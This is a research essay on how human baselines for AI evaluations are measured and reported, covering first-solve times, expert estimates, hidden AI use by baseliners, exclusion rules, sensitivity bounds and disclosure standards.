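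The selection also favored the human programs, because the researchers included only human solutions that the competition had accepted, while the AI programs included failures. Mahmud and colleagues adjusted for how many tests each program passed and still found that AI programs had about twice the odds of a runtime error. The study compared the quality of short algorithmic programs, so it can't supply completion times for jobs like munge_data, let alone for a day's work on a large codebase.

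### The first team to solve it

Hacking competitions record when the first team solves each challenge, so researchers can get human solve times without timing anyone themselves. In the 2025 cyber study that preceded the Lyptus Research project, Peters used these first-solve times for the 40 challenges in CyBench, a collection from competitions around the world. The times range from two minutes to 25 hours.

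First-solve times come from real work under pressure, and those from older competitions are unlikely to involve chatbots. Times from more recent competitions are less reliable as human baselines, because AI agents now compete and the first solver may be one of them.

The times are also hard to convert into hours of work by one expert. If a team of four solves a challenge in two hours, its members could have spent eight hours on it in total, or one member could have solved it alone. A team may also have worked on other challenges first, which would make the recorded time too long. Peters mentions both complications and treats the times as a useful proxy.

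A larger difficulty is that the record belongs to the fastest of many teams. If teams typically needed four hours, with individual times varying by a factor of two, the fastest of ten would usually finish in about 1.4 hours and the fastest of 100 in about 0.7, so the same challenge would look twice as hard in the smaller competition.

The best models in the study had a 50% time horizon of six minutes on cyber tasks, which is surprisingly short, about a tenth of METR's figure for software tasks. Peters thinks much of the gap could be because METR timed ordinary professionals, while the CyBench times came from some of the best hacking teams in the world. A model that solves the same tasks has a shorter time horizon if the people timed on them were faster. The models may also have been worse at hacking, which demands long exploration with little feedback.

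### Estimates

When nobody has timed a task, researchers can ask an expert to estimate how long it would take, though the estimate may be wrong. The expert doesn't have to do the task, so they can't secretly use AI to complete it, and someone who would refuse to work for a week without AI may agree to spend ten minutes on an estimate.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann et al., 2026) tested this risk for professional work. Investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 480 tasks and estimated how long each would take a professional. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks then did 96 of them from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an average estimate of 1.70 hours for the same tasks.

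The paper gives the error as 0.45 hours, or 33%, but the difference between 1.70 and 1.37 is 0.33 hours, or 24% of the actual time. The 0.45 figure appears to come from subtracting 1.37 from 1.82, the average estimate for all 480 tasks, which would mean comparing two different sets of tasks.

An average overestimate of 24% is fairly good, but large errors in both directions could cancel out in that average. The tasks were also short, and experts who are nearly right about tasks of one or two hours may be far off on tasks that take a week.

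The timed runs may have been wrong rather than the estimates, and comparing the two is a useful check only if the runs are sound. Vidgen and colleagues don't describe any rule about AI use for the experts doing the work. If AI had halved the time of about two in five runs, the estimates could have been right for unassisted work. That share would be high for hidden use, but not for permitted use.

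Estimates for longer tasks can be very uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that one task in its MirrorCode benchmark would take an engineer without AI between two and 17 weeks. The task is to rebuild a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines, which Claude Opus 4.7 did in 14 hours. The top of the range is more than eight times the bottom, or about three doublings, which is a year of progress if time horizons double every four months.

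Cybersecurity evaluations still rely heavily on estimated human times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in the set it uses for time horizons, and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports only a few human baselines for its six longest tasks, which take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the tasks that matter most for the newest models have the weakest evidence of how long humans take. METR has the same problem with its longest tasks.

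Money is one reason for the gap. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to quit their jobs to make time for it.

### Estimates made with AI

An estimate can itself involve AI. Peters estimated the human times for 312 of the 552 tasks in the 2025 cyber study with help from Claude 4 Opus. Peters set a few reference times by hand, had the model estimate times for some of the other tasks, reviewed the answers and repeated the process. Peters is a software engineer, not a security professional, and relied more heavily on the model as tasks became longer and more complex.

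Peters disclosed all this, but it still makes the comparison partly circular. A model might judge a task to be long because models find that kind of task hard. Other models would then tend to fail on the "long" tasks, and the success curve would fit well even if people could do those tasks quickly. The first-solve times also influenced the estimates for the other competition tasks, because Peters used CyBench challenges as reference points. Any error from relying on elite teams could therefore have spread to tasks those teams never attempted.

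For the follow-up, Peters planned to reconcile a security expert's estimates with first-solve times where these existed. This is a clear improvement because the two sources have different weaknesses. If the expert estimates ten hours and the winning team took two, the researchers at least know that the rating is uncertain.

A more ambitious possibility, mentioned in a comment on the LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, is to train AI judges to estimate task lengths, which would eliminate human baselines. Researchers could calibrate the judges on tasks that people have already timed, but errors in those times would carry over into the judges' estimates. Few timed tasks are long enough to show whether those estimates are reliable for tasks that take a week.

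### Letting people use AI

The remaining option is to drop the ban and let baseliners use AI openly. Researchers then don't have to police AI use, experts have less reason to refuse to take part, and it hardly matters if they lack practice working without AI.

Researchers can use two designs that don't require anyone to work without AI. They can compare a new model working alone with engineers who use the current model, much as Srivastava and colleagues compared their agent with AI-assisted people. Researchers can also give some engineers the current model and others the new one to measure how much the new model improves their work.

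Many studies of AI assistance still need participants who work without AI. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares people reproducing the results of scientific papers by hand with people doing so alongside an AI agent. The agent made the work faster, though only five people took part.

Researchers can also supply AI for one part of a job and forbid it for another. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed *TasteVal* to measure how well models choose and interpret experiments, separately from how well they program. They recruited 24 experts with recent experience at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts and the models described their experiments to the same AI coder, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote and ran the code. The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

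This compromise is sensible because it removes the most tedious unassisted work and gives both sides the same help with a skill that isn't under test. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best experts' results with less than half the computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a different coder could change such figures.

The narrower ban is still hard to enforce, because each attempt could last up to 120 hours and an expert could ask a chatbot for ideas while an experiment runs. A single breach could also set the human baseline for a task, because the baseline is the best attempt by any expert. There were three experts per task on average. If one expert in ten secretly broke the ban, about 27% of tasks with three experts would include at least one assisted attempt, and that attempt would have a good chance of being the best. Hidden help would probably make the experts look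 better, so Opus 5.5's true lead over unassisted experts could be larger than reported.

An openly assisted baseline also goes out of date quickly. If engineers with this year's model finish a task in two hours, engineers with next year's model will probably finish sooner, so the same task will get a different rating. Researchers also can't put the two hours on the same scale as an unassisted time from 2024. To follow a trend, they would have to record exactly which model and tools people used, keep that model available, and have people repeat some of the tasks whenever the study switches models.

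## Handling suspect runs and reporting them

Researchers who keep the ban on AI will have some flagged runs, and many of those may have been completed without AI. Suppose three experts succeed at a task in 1, 3 and 4 hours. A reviewer flags the one-hour run because a large block of working code appears without a visible source, and the screen recording has a gap at that point. The researchers have four options.

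| Choice | Task's rating (geometric mean) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the run | 2.3 hours | Too short if the baseliner used AI |
| Exclude it | 3.5 hours | Too long if the baseliner was simply fast |
| Replace it with another expert's run | 2.9 hours if the new expert takes 2 hours, 4.2 if they take 6 | Costs another run, and the result depends on who does it |
| Down-weight it by the probability that it was assisted | 2.8 hours if that probability is 58% | Nobody knows the probability precisely |

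Down-weighting counts the one-hour run as a fraction of a run. If 58% of such flags are correct, as in the earlier illustration, the fraction is 0.42 and the rating follows from

(0.42 × log 1 + log 3 + log 4) / 2.42 = log 2.8.

Weighting each run by the probability that it was unassisted corrects the average across many tasks only if that probability depends partly on completion time. Otherwise an assisted run, which is probably faster, gets the same weight as an unassisted run with the same flag.

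A reasonable policy is to exclude a run when the baseliner admits using AI or a recording shows it. When the evidence is strong but inconclusive, researchers can have a different expert repeat the task under supervision, since the original baseliner now knows the solution. Runs with only a weak flag, such as an unusually fast time, should stay in the main estimate with the flag on record. For example, *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how people judge chatbot replies, recorded speed flags on its Prolific participants for diagnosis but did not automatically exclude people because of them.

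### Excluding the fastest honest experts

Excluding flagged runs can bias the baseline as much as cheating does. The best experts work quickly, explore little and reuse their own code, so they are the honest participants most likely to be flagged.

Suppose honest times on a task follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of them between half and twice the geometric mean. A rule that removes the fastest tenth of honest runs would make the geometric mean of the rest 14% too long. If one successful run in ten were assisted and AI cut those times to 40%, leaving the assisted runs in would make the geometric mean only 9% too short, by the formula *r*^*p*. Researchers who removed every assisted run and the fastest tenth of honest runs would therefore have a larger error than if they had removed nothing.

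Repeating the excluded runs with new experts restores the number of runs but barely corrects the bias from excluding fast experts, because the new experts would on average be ordinary rather than fast. The baseline would still be 13% too long.

Automatic cut-offs for fast completion times work especially badly with so few runs. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how people perceive policy risks, excluded anyone whose time was more than three scaled median absolute deviations below the median. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the times from their median, and the study multiplied it by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. The rule is sensible for a large online survey, but for times of 1, 3 and 4 hours the cut-off is minus 1.4 hours, so it could never exclude anyone.

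Applying the rule to the logarithms of the times gives a more sensible cut-off of 50 minutes, so the researchers would keep the one-hour run. But if the slowest expert had taken 3.5 hours instead of 4, the cut-off would have been about 91 minutes and the researchers would have excluded it. Whether one person appears to have cheated shouldn't depend on how long another expert took.

### One task and a whole benchmark

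Using 3.5 hours instead of 2.3 raises this task's rating by a factor of 1.5. That matters a lot to anyone who cites the task alone, for instance as evidence that a model can do three hours of expert work.

The change in this task's rating matters much less across a benchmark. If the task is one of 50 and the other ratings stay the same, the geometric mean of all the ratings changes by 0.8%. If the researchers are interested in long tasks and have timed only five, the mean for those five changes by 9%.

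However, averaging doesn't reduce an error that affects every task in the same way. If each of the 50 tasks had one assisted run like this, the average would be wrong by the full factor of 1.5, and adding another 50 such tasks wouldn't help.

### A sensitivity analysis in order

A sensitivity analysis recalculates a result under different assumptions. When the concern is hidden assistance, researchers need to decide which runs to exclude before they know how the exclusions would change the result, because otherwise they may find reasons for the answer they prefer.

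Researchers should set the exclusion rule before they see any results, and preferably publish it with a date. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has 33 recommendations for experiments on how AI affects people, and several also apply to baselines. Researchers should define violations in advance with examples, state which ones lead to exclusion, and have blinded reviewers make the decisions. In a baseline, the reviewers will usually have to see the completion times, but they don't need to know how the models performed. The rule should also say when to repeat a run, for example when exclusions leave a task with fewer than three successful runs.

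Next, the researchers report the estimate with and without the flagged runs, so that readers can judge whether the exclusions matter. They also report the number of exclusions and the reason for each. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), a study of data visualization, made this comparison for participants who failed an attention check. Excluding them made no meaningful difference in two experiments. In a third, it changed whether three estimated effects counted as meaningful, though the differences were small.

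The researchers still have to choose a main estimate. Cruces and colleagues kept all the suspected AI users in the control group of their business-writing trial because they were comparing randomly assigned groups, and removing people could have made those groups less comparable. They also knew the direction of the error, since AI use in the control group made their estimates of AI's benefit conservative. A human baseline has no random assignment to protect, and keeping assisted runs usually makes models look less capable than they are, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety evaluation.

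When a baseline uses only the best attempt, as in Jaffe and Sherburn, comparing results with and without flagged runs is essential. If researchers exclude the winning attempt, the runner-up's score becomes the baseline, and a task with two experts, the minimum in that study, has only one attempt left. The formula *r*^*p* doesn't apply because the baseline isn't an average.

The last step is to allow for undetected assistance. Researchers have to assume a range for *p*, the share of the remaining successful runs that were assisted, with little evidence for any particular value. For experienced programmers, the obvious reference points are METR's 6%, with a confidence interval that reaches 15%, and the 35% in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), about 14% of 500 participants, who were not selected as experts, did not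 fully comply with a temporary ban on AI assistants. The researchers monitored ChatGPT use through a browser extension and relied on self-reports for other assistants.

The speed ratio *r* is also uncertain. Suppose a model's measured time horizon, after exclusions, is 120 minutes. Dividing by *r*^*p* gives these corrected horizons in minutes:

| Effect of AI on completion time | 5% of runs assisted | 15% assisted | 35% assisted |
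|---|---|---|---|
| 20% longer (*r* = 1.2) | 119 | 117 | 113 |
| 30% shorter (*r* = 0.7) | 122 | 127 | 136 |
| 60% shorter (*r* = 0.4) | 126 | 138 | 165 |

The bounds are therefore 113 and 165 minutes. A study with nearly complete screen recordings could defend stopping at 15%, which narrows the bounds to 117 and 138 minutes, but a study without any monitoring probably couldn't. The table also uses the same rate of assistance for short and long tasks. If assistance could be more common on long tasks, the researchers should apply a larger correction to those tasks and refit the success curve.

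Bounds for a single task are much wider. If the researchers exclude the one-hour run, but one of the two remaining baseliners also used AI and finished in 40% of the time they would have needed without it, the task's true rating is 5.5 hours instead of 3.5.

Another method avoids assuming a value for *r*. In the field experiment *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), some participants never produced a document, so the researchers removed results from the top and then the bottom of the group with more documents to get upper and lower bounds on the effect. A baseline study could similarly assume that at most 10% of its runs were assisted, then calculate the average without the fastest tenth and again without the slowest tenth. With the spread of times assumed above, the average would rise by 14% in the first case and fall by 13% in the second. The upper bound is more relevant because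 assisted runs are more likely to be fast.

### Treating the baseliner fairly

Punishing a participant should require stronger evidence than excluding their run. Researchers can reasonably exclude a run that has a 60% chance of being assisted, since they lose only one data point. If they refused to pay people on the same evidence, about four in ten of those they treated as cheats would be honest.

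To treat baseliners fairly, researchers should get their consent before the first task, after telling them what will be recorded, who will see it, how long it will be kept and what happens if a run is flagged. The guidelines for randomized trials recommend telling participants about interaction logging, having them actively agree, and letting them consent separately to different uses of their data. A baseliner might, for example, agree to a screen recording but not to a camera in the room or publication of the video. Someone who refuses should be able to withdraw before starting, or work on a computer that the study supplies.

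When a run is flagged, the researchers should show the baseliner the evidence and ask a neutral question, such as "Where did this function come from?" An honest expert may be able to produce an old project or a page of notes within minutes. The researchers should ask soon after the run, since people forget why they wrote a particular line, and they shouldn't demand the person's private messages or full browser history. The same guidelines suggest naming a contact person and setting a time for replies, such as 24 to 48 hours, which would also suit a dispute about a flag.

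A baseliner who was simply fast could also offer to do a similar task under supervision, on paid time. A quick success would support their account, but a slower one wouldn't prove they had cheated, because people vary from task to task and many work worse when watched.

If the researchers are still unsure whether a baseliner used AI, they should pay in full, including any bonus, even if they exclude the run. Reporting someone to a freelance platform could cost that person far more than a day's wages, so the researchers should do it only with direct evidence, such as a recording of a chatbot writing the solution. They should not penalize a baseliner who reports their own accidental breach.

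### What Wei and colleagues found

Readers can't assess any of these decisions unless the researchers report them, and most reports of human baselines give little detail. Wei and colleagues reviewed research on measurement theory and AI evaluation to derive recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines. They condensed these into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably.

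*HumanVQA* (2026) found similar gaps in a narrower field. It examined reports on the 101 benchmarks in VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing models that interpret images. A language model located the relevant passages, and a researcher checked every entry. Forty-nine benchmarks had a human baseline and 47 of those gave a score, but only one stated a time limit. The audit didn't record whether the reports mentioned AI use. Since even time limits were so rarely reported, it seems unlikely that many reports described how a ban on AI was enforced.

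### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for describing tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in the reports that AI developers publish with new models. They consulted 23 experts and settled on 28 criteria, each worth one point if a report fully satisfies it and half a point if it partly does. Scores reflect how well a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was.

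Three of the criteria concern human baselines. One covers the number of participants, their qualifications and their recruitment, and another covers their scores. The third covers the conditions they worked under. To get half a point, a report must state how much time participants had and what resources they could use, such as internet access. To get full credit, it must also state the incentives and how much time participants actually spent. The report must mention any problems the researchers observed, including poor compliance with instructions.

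McCaslin and colleagues draw on Wei and colleagues' review for several of their points about baselines. For example, researchers should ideally calculate in advance how many participants they need, and they should disclose in their report if participants took a shortened version of the test.

The standard's scored criteria don't require a report to say how researchers verified that participants followed the rules, how many runs they monitored, or how many they flagged. If researchers never checked for AI use, they will have observed no problems, so their report can omit the subject and still get full credit. McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a report has neglected a criterion that applies only in some cases.

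Their own model answer illustrates this. It describes 15 imaginary experts who work remotely, earn up to $200 extra for high scores and may use the internet but not AI tools. It reports a survey of how hard they tried and even one person's technical difficulties, but not whether anyone checked that the experts followed the ban on AI.

McCaslin and colleagues discuss the problem in provisional advice on uplift studies, which is not part of the scored standard. They warn that control participants may use commercial AI tools "after hours", outside the test environment. They suggest lending participants devices with monitoring tools, reporting what the researchers did to prevent violations, and describing notable cases. These measures would be just as useful for a human baseline.

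Perhaps few developers meet even the existing criteria. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found that developers reported many details inconsistently and omitted a few entirely. Secrecy is sometimes justified. Three of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners were unlikely to be published because of security or commercial concerns. But disclosing the number of runs flagged for AI use would give little help to anyone trying to build a weapon.

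### A disclosure statement

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) give one of the better published accounts of an expert baseline in *ABC-Bench*. They recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, gave them up to five hours per task and paid them $200 for each task they finished. They told the biologists not to use AI and checked by using the screenshot feature of the freelance platform Upwork and comparing the submissions with answers from AI models.

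These are real checks, although screenshots can miss a chatbot that is open only briefly, and a fixed fee gives experts a reason to finish quickly. In their account of the baseline, Liu and colleagues don't say how many submissions looked suspicious or how they handled them. Their main result probably holds anyway, because every model they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, and experts secretly using AI would most likely have made that lead look smaller than it was.

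A benchmark paper could cover the missing details in one paragraph. The figures in this example are invented, but they match the calculations above:

> We told baseliners not to use chatbots, coding agents, AI code completion or AI search summaries. They worked remotely on computers we supplied. We paid $150 an hour whether or not we used the run, plus $50 for success. We have complete screen recordings of 92 of the 100 successful runs, but we did not monitor phones or other devices. Two reviewers who had not seen the models' results applied an exclusion rule we published before the first run. They flagged seven runs, and we excluded five, two because the baseliners admitted using AI and three because recordings showed it. The model's time horizon is 120 minutes without those five runs and 115 with them. If up to 15% of the remaining runs were assisted, and AI multiplied their completion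 times by between 0.4 and 1.2, the horizon is between 117 and 138 minutes.

Developers who quote the human result in their own reports should include this paragraph or a shorter version of it. STREAM already requires them to repeat the other details of a baseline, even when someone else measured it. Researchers who made no checks can still disclose this in one sentence: "We asked baseliners not to use AI and did not verify that they complied."
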